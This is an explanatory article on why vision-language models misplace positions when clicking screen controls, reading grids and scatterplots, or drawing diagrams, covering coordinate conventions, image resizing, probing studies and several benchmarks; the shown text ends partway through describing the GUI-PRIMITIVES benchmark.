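# Why vision-language models misplace points and draw inaccurate diagrams

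## How a vision-language model turns an image or a request into positions

Vision-language models, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, are AI models that take images and text as input and write text, including numbers and program code. People ask them to click buttons on a screen, read values off a chart, find objects in a photograph or draw geometric figures. These tasks require positions as well as names, and the models often identify something correctly but misplace it. For example, they pick out the correct button but click beside it, or state correctly that a line touches a circle but draw the line cutting through it.

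OpenAI warns in its guide to image input that its models struggle with precise localisation, such as identifying chess positions. Anthropic describes Claude's coordinates as approximate in its own guide, *Vision*. Researchers call the task of finding the place in an image that a piece of text describes grounding. In *GroundAnything*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra averaged 71.35% over 30 grounding benchmarks, which ranged from photographs and crowded scenes to documents and screenshots. Their own model, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained for grounding, averaged 72.42%. These averages combine several kinds of score, so they are only a rough measure. Still, a small model trained for grounding roughly matched one of the strongest general models, so skill at locating things probably does not come automatically with general ability.

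### From pixels to vectors

When a user sends a screenshot and asks the model to click the Save icon, software on the model maker's side first shrinks the image if it is too large. The model then divides the image into patches, small squares that it treats as single units. Patches are 14 pixels wide in three open model families, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). InternVL3.5 works on images 448 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 32 by 32 patches, and Gemma 3 works on images 896 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 64 by 64. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that the newer Qwen3-VL takes each image at its own resolution, so a larger image produces more patches.

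The vision encoder then turns the image into a list of vectors. A 14-by-14-pixel patch in three colours holds 588 numbers, which the encoder in Qwen2.5-VL converts into a vector of 1,280 numbers. Over 32 layers, the encoder mixes in information from other patches, so the final vector describes the patch in its surroundings.

This machinery does not track order on its own, so the model needs a position encoding, a signal that gives each patch's location in the image. *AQuaUI* (2026), a method that removes some of a screenshot's patches to save computation, has to give every remaining patch its original row and column. Otherwise the model would process those patches as if they were side by side and lose the geometry it needs to find a control.

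A connector then carries the vectors into the language model. In Qwen3-VL a small two-layer network merges each 2-by-2 group of vectors into one visual token. Qwen2.5-VL has the same arrangement, so with its 14-pixel patches one token stands for a square of 28 by 28 pixels. From there, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL, the tokens enter the language model's context just as the embeddings of words do. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, to preserve low-level detail alongside the more abstract features. Anthropic and OpenAI say much less about the insides of their models, but they meter images in blocks of 28 by 28 and 32 by 32 pixels, which looks like the same sort of design. (Both companies call these larger blocks patches.)

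When the language model starts to write its answer, it has a grid of vectors, each with a row and a column attached but no pixel coordinates.

### Coordinates as digits

The model usually writes its click as ordinary text, such as "x=523, y=217". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, explain that the model has to learn from examples how to convert position encodings into these digits. If tokens are 28 pixels wide, for instance, a token with 37 others to its left starts at pixel 1,036, and the model must learn that multiplication. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule learned this way works for the screen sizes in the training data but fails on larger ones. They also write that position encodings are the only source of information about location. That seems a little too strong, since moving an icon by a few pixels changes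 the contents of its patch and hence the patch's vector. But the contents can presumably only refine a rough position that comes from the encoding.

Ordinary training gives little help with the conversion. A language model learns by next-token prediction: at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Suppose the correct x is 500 and the model writes numbers one digit at a time. The penalty is then

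$$L = -\log p(5) \;-\; \log p(0 \mid 5) \;-\; \log p(0 \mid 5,0).$$

This formula uses only the probabilities of the correct digits. If the target is 500 and a model gives the first digit, 5, a probability of 0.6, the first term is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 is on the digit 4, which could lead to 499, or on the digit 9, which could lead to 900. This penalty is the same even though 499 is one pixel from the target and 900 is 400 pixels away. If anything, 900 is the better match digit by digit, because it shares two digits with 500 while 499 shares none.

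A model can still learn that 499 and 500 are neighbours, because training sets contain many similar targets at slightly different positions, and a model that fits them all will tend to spread its probability over nearby numbers. But this training doesn't reward a near miss for being close, so some developers weight the penalty by numerical distance or add a later round of training that rewards the location itself.

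Yu and colleagues replace digits with 1,000 dedicated coordinate tokens, one for each value from 0 to 999, so their model predicts each coordinate in one step instead of three. Next-token prediction still doesn't account for distance, because 499 and 900 are just two of the 999 wrong tokens.

### Coordinate frames and resizing

A pair of numbers specifies a position only within a coordinate frame, which consists of the origin, the units and the size of the image the numbers refer to. The origin is usually the top-left corner, with y increasing downwards. Three conventions are in use for the units.

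Claude gives positions in pixels of the resized image, as Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* specifies. In OpenAI's guide to computer use, whose examples run on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, the model returns clicks in pixels of the screenshot it received. Qwen2.5-VL also uses raw pixels.

Gemini uses normalised coordinates, which express a position as a fraction of the image's width and height, and scales them from 0 to 1000. Google's *Image understanding* describes this convention for boxes around objects, and Google's guide to computer use describes it for clicks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists normalised grounding data among the model's changes, so a program written for Qwen2.5-VL may well misread Qwen3-VL's coordinates. The prompt can also change the convention. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* (2026) advises developers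 to ask for boxes on a fixed grid from 0 to 999.

The plain fraction from 0 to 1 is rarer among the big commercial models. Anthropic's conversion code produces it as an intermediate step. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026), a benchmark of clicking tasks, needed a parser for all three conventions to read the answers of 19 models.

The order of the numbers also varies. Gemini's boxes start with the smallest y, while the format OpenAI recommends starts with the smallest x. A program that mixes the two up flips every box across the diagonal of the image.

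The large advantage of normalised coordinates is that they stay the same when an image is resized, so the middle of the picture is at 500 however far the software shrinks it. They are slightly less precise than raw pixels. On a screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, one unit covers 3.84 pixels across and 2.16 pixels down. Wang and colleagues kept raw pixels partly to avoid this mismatch between the horizontal and vertical scales.

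When a model answers in pixel coordinates, resizing the image can turn a correct answer into a click in the wrong place. If the model accepts at most 1,568 pixels on the long side, the software shrinks a 3840 by 2160 screenshot by a factor of 3840/1568, or about 2.45. An icon 24 pixels wide becomes 9.8 pixels wide, which is smaller than one patch. If the model answers (812, 433), the program that controls the mouse has to multiply both numbers by the same factor, which gives (1989, 1060) on the real screen. If the program skips this step, it clicks at (812, 433), about 1,330 pixels from where the model pointed, and a benchmark would record a miss even though the model's answer was correct.

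The figure of 1,568 pixels is a simplification of Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gave the Claude 4.6 models a second limit of 1.15 megapixels. The current documentation limits both the long side and the number of visual tokens, and the token limit is the stricter one for most screenshots. Under these rules, an older Claude model receives the 3840 by 2160 screenshot at 1456 by 819, reduced by a factor of 2.64, so (812, 433) corresponds to (2142, 1142) in the original. A program that assumed a long side of 1,568 pixels would click about 170 pixels from that point, or seven times the icon's width. Claude 4.7 and later models receive the same screenshot at 2576 by 1449, reduced by a factor of 1.49, which leaves the icon 16 pixels wide.

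The system can shrink an image even when both sides are within the size limit, because there is also a limit on tokens. In Anthropic's example, a scanned A4 page of 1075 by 1520 pixels needs 2,145 tokens, but the older models allow only 1,568, so the system shrinks the page to 924 by 1307. According to Anthropic, overlooking this rule is the most common cause of misaligned coordinates. Developers can now have the system reject an oversized image instead of resizing it without warning.

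OpenAI's image size limits have changed more. Jahin and Parvez used a limit of about 1,024 pixels on the long side for OpenAI's models. By default, GPT-5.4 shrinks an image to at most 2,048 pixels, whereas GPT-6 Astra keeps a 3840 by 2160 screenshot at full size. Resizing affects how older scores should be read. On one benchmark of 1,581 screenshots, Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, and an evaluation that skipped this step would have attributed most of the resulting misses to the model.

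Google publishes no pixel limit of this kind for its current models. Its *Media resolution* instead sets a token budget per image for Gemini 3 and 4, and recommends a larger one for computer use, which still allows a rough comparison. The fourth column of the table below gives the width of the square that each token has to cover, calculated by dividing the screen evenly among the tokens.

| Model | The 3840 × 2160 screenshot arrives as | Image tokens or blocks | Width of screen per token | Clicks returned in |
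|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (default) | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 | 32 pixels | pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 | 42 pixels | pixels of the resized image |
| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 73 pixels | pixels of the resized image |
| Gemini 3 and 4 (computer-use setting) | not published | about 2,240 | 61 pixels | 0 to 1000 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 (default) | not published | about 1,120 | 86 pixels | 0 to 1000 |

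In every row of the table, a 24-pixel icon is smaller than the square of screen that one token covers. The model can still see the icon, because a token's vector has a thousand or more numbers and can hold a lot of detail about its square. But the token's row and column aren't precise enough to hit the icon, so the model has to work out where it is within the square from the contents of one or a few vectors.

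### Three routes to a diagram

In drawing, the request comes in as words and the positions are what the model must produce. It can do this in three ways.

One is to produce pixels instead of text, using an image generator, which can be a whole model or part of one. OpenAI's GPT Image models are image generators. GPT-6 Astra can call them as a tool, in which case it passes on a description and the image generator places the lines. The picture comes with no list of coordinates, so anyone who wants to know whether two lines are parallel has to measure them. Claude cannot generate images, so its diagrams are always some form of code.

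In the most common kind of code, the model writes a drawing program and chooses every coordinate in it. The program might be in SVG, a format for web graphics, or TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. The positions are easy to inspect, but the model has to work out the geometry itself. Suppose the request is for a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (2, 4) and a circle through all three. The circle's centre is (3, 1) and its radius is the square root of 10, about 3.16. If the model writes (3, 1.5) and a radius of 3.35, the circle passes through the two bottom corners but misses the top one by 0.66. The picture is then wrong even if all the words in the program are right, including a comment that names the circumscribed circle.

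The model can also write code that states relations, as constructions or constraints, and let a geometry engine such as GeoGebra compute the coordinates. For the same figure, it would write the equivalent of "the circle through A, B and C". It can still specify the wrong circle, but it can't misplace the centre through its own bad arithmetic.

### How researchers score positions

Researchers use probes to find out whether a model has lost a position or merely failed to report it. A probe is a small predictor trained on the model's internal vectors to test what information they contain. A simple probe for position might be a linear formula that predicts a patch's row and column from its vector. If the predictions are accurate, the information is present at that stage, but the probe doesn't show whether the model uses it when writing its answer.

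For clicks the standard measure is point-in-box accuracy, the share of predicted points that fall inside the target's bounding box. A click at $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ counts as correct when

$$x_1 \le \hat{x} \le x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad y_1 \le \hat{y} \le y_2,$$

where the four limits are the sides of the box. This measure misses the size of the error: a click one pixel outside the icon scores the same zero as a click in the opposite corner of the screen. Jahin and Parvez add a looser version, which accepts any point within two target diagonals of the centre of the box. For a 24-pixel icon that is 68 pixels. Comparing the two separates near misses from clicks on the wrong thing, although, as they point out, neither reveals a pattern such as a systematic reversal of direction. Both also count some answers as misplacements that are hardly answers at all. The older open model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision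 gave a default coordinate on about 42% of their items.

For boxes and other shapes, researchers use the overlap score, also called intersection over union or IoU. It divides the area that two shapes share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Intersection over union runs from 0 for shapes that do not overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A 24-pixel square drawn 6 pixels too far to the right scores 0.6, while the same error on a 240-pixel square scores 0.95. When the shapes do not overlap, the score does not measure how far apart they are.

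For diagrams written as code, the first check is the compile rate, which is the share of generated drawing programs that run and produce a picture. It separates failing to draw anything from drawing something in the wrong place, but it doesn't measure whether the picture is correct, so the program with the misplaced circle would pass.

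## Copying a coloured grid and reading points off a scatterplot

Coloured grids and scatterplots are about the simplest pictures in which position matters. Their contents are easy to recognise, and a program can generate thousands of them with known answers. Researchers therefore use them to find out whether a model loses position information in the vision encoder, in the language model or between the two.

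Several of these researchers conclude that models encode the right position but fail to put it into words. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. It tested four commercial models on seven very easy tasks, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07% accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.84%. Probes trained on the vision encoders of two small open models solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the information was in the encoder and the fault seemed to lie with the language model.

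The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the argument from probes is still in use. It compares a probe trained on the task with a model that was only prompted, so its strength depends largely on whether that comparison is fair.

### How copying breaks down on denser grids

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark for grid copying. The model receives a square grid of solid-coloured cells and a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the matching matrix of numbers. It is instructed to give only the matrix, with no reasoning first. The image is always 512 by 512 pixels, so the cells shrink from 57 pixels wide in a 9 by 9 grid to 16 pixels wide in a 32 by 32 grid.

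The table gives two scores, in per cent, for four commercial models from the second half of 2025. Exact match, listed first, is the share of grids the model copies without error, and cell accuracy is the share of individual cells it gets right. With three colours, guessing gets about 33% of the cells right.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 / 99.9 | 0.0 / 65.6 | 0.0 / 41.5 | 0.0 / 33.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
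| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 94.3 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 64.4 | 0.0 / 34.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.0 / 100.0 | 97.3 / 100.0 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 38.5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 47.3 / 84.3 | 0.0 / 35.0 |

Scoring by exact match makes the decline look more abrupt than it is. A 20 by 20 grid has 400 cells, so a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each cell would copy only $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%, of such grids perfectly. Gemini-3-Flash got 87.8% of the cells right at this size but copied no grid perfectly. GPT-5-mini does get abruptly worse between 6 by 6 and 9 by 9, though, because its cell accuracy drops from 99.9% to 65.6%.

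GPT-5-mini's cell accuracy of zero at 32 by 32 needs a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe both GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash as collapsing towards the level of guessing at this size, but a model that guessed would score 33%. Misplaced colours are very unlikely to make all 1,024 cells wrong in grid after grid.

GPT-5-mini's 0.0% probably reflects missing or malformed output, so it doesn't measure how well the model locates cells. According to the paper's appendix, the scoring program first tries to read the answer as a Python list, then looks for separate rows, and finally collects all the whole numbers and accepts them if their count matches the number of cells. An answer that fails all three attempts scores 0% for its grid. The appendix also limits output to 2,048 tokens. A 32 by 32 matrix has 1,024 digits plus commas and brackets, or about 2,100 tokens if each symbol takes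 one. If the limit applied to GPT-5-mini, its answers would have been cut off just before the end. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the limit applied to the commercial models or how many answers were unreadable.

Unreadable answers may also affect a comparison between the two Gemini models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Pro does worse than the smaller Gemini-3-Flash on 20 by 20 grids, because it got 84.3% of the cells right against Flash's 87.8%. But Pro copied 47.3% of the grids perfectly, while Flash copied none perfectly. Pro's remaining grids must average about 70%, and its accuracy is evenly lower across the whole grid. If some answers scored zero because of their format, that would produce this even loss, but this explanation is a guess without a count of such answers.

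Two open models from 2025 fail earlier. InternVL3.5-8B got 98.1% of the cells right at 6 by 6 and 35.6% at 12 by 12, while Qwen3-VL-8B got 71.2% and 35.0%. (Qwen's exact-match scores are unreliable. At 4 by 4 the paper lists 0% exact match alongside 96.6% cell accuracy, but one error in every 16-cell grid would already cap cell accuracy at 93.75%.)

### Losing the place

Zhang and colleagues also mapped how often the models got each position in the grid right. In the two open models, accuracy falls towards the right and then towards the bottom, and recovers a little in the last rows. GPT-5-mini stays fairly accurate only in the top-left corner. GPT-5.2 has horizontal stripes of errors at 20 by 20. The models write the matrix from left to right and from top to bottom, so these patterns suggest that they lose their place while writing. If a model skips one cell, every later number in the row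 moves one step to the left, and the rest of the row scores about as well as guessing even if the model read all the colours correctly. Gemini-3-Flash fits this explanation less well, because its least accurate rows at 20 by 20 are at the very top and bottom.

Increasing the number of colours from three to ten raised Qwen3-VL-8B's cell accuracy on 6 by 6 grids from 69.6% to 82.2%, even though a guess was much less likely to be right. This also suggests that the model's problem is not telling colours apart, since more colours should have made that harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a varied grid has more landmarks, which help the model keep track of its position. On 9 by 9 grids, however, accuracy fell from 40.0% with three colours to 34.0% with ten, which is still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

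Larger models mostly do better. GPT-5.2 far outperforms GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-VL-32B gets 62.4% of the cells right at 12 by 12, against 35.0% for the 8B version. The two Qwen models have the same type of vision encoder, so most of that improvement probably comes from the language model. The 38B version of InternVL3.5 has an encoder with 6 billion parameters, compared with 300 million in the 14B version, yet it gets only 39.6% of the cells right at 12 by 12, against 46.2% for the 14B version. A bigger encoder evidently does not help if the rest of the model can't use it.

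### Characters and plain squares

Putting something readable in every cell might help a model keep its place. Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, gave Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells, each filled or empty. One set of images showed the grids as typed characters, with a full stop for an empty cell and # for a filled one. Another showed the same grids as plain black and white squares. Both sets were images, so the vision encoder had to process them.

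Levental scored the copies by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the cells marked as filled that really are filled, with recall $R$, the share of the filled cells that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

| Model | Characters | Plain squares | Squares with 0 or 1 printed inside (3 grids) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 79.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 51.1% |
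| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 85.7% |

The gap between characters and plain squares is 34 to 54 points. Claude's score on the squares is hardly better than chance. The grids average about 60 filled cells, and Claude marked about 45, which would score roughly 23% if placed at random. Some answers on denser grids of squares were also not really attempts to copy them. Gemini repeated the same L-shaped pattern whatever the image contained, and ChatGPT often wrote rows of 16 or 17 cells.

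Levental concludes that the models behave as if they locate things through text recognition, reading characters in an order that preserves their positions. The labelled squares support this, since printing a 0 or a 1 in each cell brought Claude and Gemini back to about 80% or more. The labels seem to have helped ChatGPT too, though less, as its scores on the same three grids rose from about 44%, 30% and 30% with plain squares to 59.6%, 51.5% and 48.4% with labels. Levental, however, writes that the labels made ChatGPT worse.

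This experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Typed characters put a separate mark in every cell, including the empty ones, while plain squares merge into black areas and blank stretches with nothing to count. Gridlines barely helped Claude (32.6%), which is some evidence against it, but cells between gridlines still look alike. Drawing a circle or star in every cell would be a better control, which Levental leaves for future work.

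The coloured grids also show that models don't always need text to copy a grid accurately. GPT-5.2 copied 94.3% of the 12 by 12 grids in Grid2Matrix without an error, and those grids contained no characters. Levental's grids, however, had 225 cells instead of 144, and Levental uploaded them five at a time through the companies' websites, with a single trial for each condition.

### What a vision encoder keeps of a grid

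To find out whether the encoder or the language model was at fault, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using 8,000 grids. Both probes identified 100.0% of the cells in 32-by-32 grids, whereas the full models were already close to guessing on 12-by-12 grids. The researchers call this gap "digital agnosia", after the neurological condition in which people with intact eyesight fail to recognise what they see.

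The probe's task is much easier than the full model's, though. The encoder produces a 32 by 32 map of vectors, one for each patch. The probe rescales this map to the size of the grid and applies the same small classifier to every cell. The researchers' code supplies each cell's location, so the probe only has to identify the colour. On a 32 by 32 grid, each patch contains exactly one cell, and the probe identifies the colour of that plain square from its own vector. A probe given the raw pixels would also pass this test. The full model has to find each cell itself, keep its place in the row, and write more than a thousand numbers in the right order.

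The result shows that the encoder preserves the colours, but it is much weaker evidence that the encoder represents each cell's position in a form the language model can use. The probe also reads the vectors before the model merges each 2-by-2 group into one token. That merger could lose detail in the 32-by-32 grid, where one token represents four cells, but it can hardly explain the failures in the 12-by-12 grid, where a cell is larger than the area one token covers.

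The probes also make errors on denser grids, depending on how the cells line up with the patches. Cell accuracy for InternVL3.5 is 98.8% at 48 by 48 and 69.3% at 64 by 64. For Qwen3-VL it is 72.3% and 54.8%. Accuracy doesn't decline steadily with density, but peaks at 32 by 32 and again at 48 by 48. At 48 by 48, every block of two by two patches contains exactly three by three cells, so the patch borders cut the cells in a repeating pattern. At nearby sizes, the cell borders fall in different places from patch to patch, and one vector often has to represent several colours. The probes tend to be most accurate for the colour that fills most of the patch.

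Zhang and colleagues sorted the cells into those entirely inside a patch, those that touch its edge and those that cross that edge, and accuracy falls in that order. This explains why accuracy is lower at 64 by 64 than at some neighbouring sizes, such as 62 or 65. At 64 by 64, each patch holds exactly four cells, and all of them touch an edge. The neighbouring sizes have some cells entirely inside a patch, which raise the average.

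The same effect could presumably make a small icon or chart marker easier or harder to read depending on which pixels it occupies. The effect doesn't explain why the open models fail on 9 by 9 grids, where every cell is large enough to contain several whole patches.

### Where a dot's coordinates go missing

Scatterplots are closer than coloured grids to the charts people use, and they let researchers examine a model's internal processing more directly. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) introduces FUGU, a benchmark built from 768 scatterplots with 1 to 16 dots each. Every dot has a unique combination of shape and colour and sits on whole-number coordinates. The questions ask for the number of dots, the position of one dot, the distance between two dots, the highest or lowest dot, and the mean position.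 Overall accuracies reported in October 2025 were 69.3% for InternVL3 14B, 55.7% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 55% for LLaMA-3.2 11B.

They first used activation patching, which is unrelated to image patches, to see which vectors carry a dot's position. Suppose a red star is at (2, 3) in one plot and at (6, 5) in another, and the model is asked where the star is. While the model processes the first plot, the researchers replace the vectors around the star with those from the same places in the second plot. If the model now answers (6, 5), the replaced vectors determined the answer.

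Replacing the vectors around the dots works every time before the encoder's first layer, because it amounts to pasting a piece of one picture into the other. It works less and less often in deeper layers. Replacing all the other vectors there doesn't fully work either, and replacing the whole layer always works better than replacing either part. So the encoder spreads the information about a dot over much of the image, and the answer depends on several parts of it together.

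LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often list the dots' coordinates before they answer. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for such lists, LLaMA-3.2 got 91% of the coordinates right on the simplest plots but only 20% on the most crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision never exceeded 60%, and InternVL3 stayed close to perfect. Supplying the correct coordinates substantially improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so misread positions were clearly one cause of their errors. But when plots had 16 to 128 dots and the questions were about the whole cloud, such as how strong a correlation is, the correct coordinates made the answers worse.

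Probes then recovered the dots' positions with 100% accuracy from the encoders of all three models. Inside the language models, the probes' accuracy stayed fairly high for InternVL3, dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision, and rose gradually for LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the positions are lost in passing from vision to language. InternVL3, where the probes lose the least accuracy, is also the best of the three at reporting positions, which fits this account.

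But the probes had different inputs in the encoder and the language model. In the encoder, a probe reads every patch at once, which for LLaMA-3.2 means 1,601 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or about two million numbers. In the language model, it reads only the vectors of the words in the prompt. A drop in probe performance between the two shows that those word vectors don't contain the position in a form that a linear probe can read. In LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, the language model also processes the image tokens, which may still contain the position for later layers to retrieve.

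Distances make the difference between containing information and using it especially clear. A probe on LLaMA-3.2's encoder predicted the distance between two dots with 100% accuracy, yet the model itself answered only 56.6% of the distance questions correctly. The model doesn't read the distance off the image. It writes down coordinates for the two dots, puts them into the formula

$$d = \sqrt{(x_2 - x_1)^2 + (y_2 - y_1)^2}$$

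and works out the result. Errors can enter with the coordinates or with the arithmetic. Supplying the true coordinates did not improve LLaMA-3.2's distances, so Tartaglini and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the squares and square roots. In one example the model correctly arrived at the square root of 17, which is about 4.12, and rounded it to 5. Most of its answers were within one unit of the truth. The distance that the probe found in the encoder played no visible part in this calculation.

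Stronger models had already solved the position task when the study appeared. GPT-5 scored 100.0% on positions and 99.8% on distances, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6% and 100.0%. But GPT-5 scored only 19.7% on the mean position, which is strange given its perfect score on positions. A problem with the length or format of its answers seems more likely than misplaced dots, but the study doesn't break the score down.

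### Drawn figures and bare points

On geometry questions, a probe's success can depend greatly on what the picture contains. *NoReGeo* (Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, tested more than 45 models on 2,500 elementary problems, such as whether three points lie on a line. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For models that accept images, each problem comes with either a dotted image, which shows only labelled points, or a full image, which adds the lines between them. The best commercial model reached about 65% and the best open one about 55%, against 74.5% for people, who worked from the dotted images. The commercial models were all from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, and the study doesn't report how many there were.

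The researchers also trained probes on CLIP ViT-B/32, an older vision encoder, using 10,000 images for each of eight yes-or-no questions. They conclude that a probe on the unchanged encoder solves the tasks almost perfectly, so the geometry is present in the encoder and the language models fail to access it. The table compares the probes' scores with those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would score about 50%.

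| Question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, points only | Probe, points only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full figure | Probe, full figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are three points on one line? | 51% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Is the segment a diameter? | 52% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Does the triangle fit in a semicircle? | 43% | 59% | 99% | 96% |
| Is the polygon symmetric? | 47% | 74% | 99% | 100% |
| Are two points mirror images? | 50% | 63% | 62% | 94% |
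| Parallel, perpendicular or right angle (average of three) | 48% | 76% | 63% | 84% |

On full figures, the model matches the probe on four of the six rows, so on those rows it has no visual information that it fails to express in its answers. A clear gap remains for mirror images and for angles and parallels. On bare points, the model is close to chance on every row, but the probe averages only 72.9%. The "almost perfect" result of 92.6% applies only to full figures.

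The probes also fail when the style of picture changes. Those trained on full figures averaged 61.4% on bare points, and those trained on bare points averaged 49.2% on full figures. Probes that had learned the geometric relation itself should have done better. These probes probably learned a visual cue instead, such as the drawn triangle collapsing into a single stroke when three points are on one line.

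Abdullaeva and colleagues add that fine-tuning alone doesn't produce geometric understanding. However, they report fine-tuning only the CLIP encoder, which raised the averages to 97.4% on full figures and 83.9% on bare points. Their results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning a full vision-language model would produce that understanding.

### A fairer test of what models see

A fair comparison would give the probe only the information the model has when it answers. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) comes closest to this. The model sees two images of the same four squiggles in different places. One squiggle in the first image has a marker, and the model has to pick the same squiggle from four options in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

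The model scored 41%, while a probe that read only the vectors at the point where the model gives its answer scored 64%. Most of this 23-point gap remains after correcting for the model's bias towards certain answer letters. A readout that was given the shapes' locations in both images scored 100%, but 36 points of its 59-point lead over the model come from having those locations, which the model has to work out.

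The gap disappears when the model has to match corresponding points in photographs of different objects of the same kind. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 43.8% on this task and the probe scored 43.3%. Where there was a gap, the information was still in the image tokens but never reached the place where the model writes its answer.

Zhaoning Zhang also tested whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads. Removing the signal, or making it two or four times as strong, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. So although the probe found the right answer inside the model, the signal it read had almost no effect on how accurately the model answered.

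*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to detect black stones on boards with at most 49 of them, then tested whether it still worked on fuller boards. This guards against a probe that has only memorised its training images, although a program outside the model still adds up the stones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to see what it could score by chance. The paper points out that even a chance-level score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because another kind of probe might find it.

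### What fine-tuning adds

The most direct way to make the comparison fairer is to train the whole model on the task, not just the probe. Tartaglini and colleagues did this with up to 100,000 examples. The table shows the effect on the position task.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Probe on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 63.9% | 91.7% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 41.9% | 88.0% | 100% |
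| InternVL3 14B | 91.5% | 99.2% | 100% |

Most of the gap between model and probe closed, so a large part of it came from the models' lack of practice at this task, which the probes had been trained on. The models needed far more practice than the probes, though, which trained on 1,200 images each. Scores on distances rose from 56.6% to 87.3% for LLaMA-3.2 and from 69.7% to 87.7% for InternVL3, but only from 33.8% to 36.3% for LLaVA-OneVision.

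Across all nine tasks in the training set, the models scored between 77.7% and 85.9% on new plots. Tartaglini and colleagues emphasise that no model became perfect, and see this as a sign of fundamental limits in the architecture. But the models reached 98% to 99% on the plots they had trained on, so the architecture can produce the right answers. The models generalised less well to new plots, and more varied training might improve that.

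Matching points between photographs in *Seen but Unsaid* required much less training. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 examples raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%, with changes to about 0.02% of its parameters, all in the parts that compare the two images. A slightly larger set of changes, spread across all layers, raised accuracy to 79.2%. Both versions also improved on sets of photographs that were not used in training.

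## Clicking a control on a screen and marking a spot in a photograph

A question about a scatterplot usually describes the point directly, such as "the red star". Instructions for using a computer often describe a control only by its surroundings, as in "click the icon to the right of Save". The model then has to understand the spatial relation as well as produce a position, and a wrong click alone doesn't show which of the two it got wrong.

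Jahin and Parvez designed GUI-PRIMITIVES (August 2026) to tell these failures apart. Its 994 instructions come in pairs. Both instructions in a pair use the same screenshot and name the same control, called the anchor, but they give different relations to it, such as "left of" and "right of". The two instructions therefore have different correct controls, so a model that always clicks the most eye-catching control gets at most one of them right.

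The benchmark covers seven relations: left or right, above or below, inside or outside a panel (containment), same row or same column (alignment), nearest or farthest (proximity), place in a list, and fully visible or partly hidden (occlusion). Of the instructions, 290 use real desktop screenshots. The other 704, including all those on containment and occlusion, use artificial screens drawn by a program.

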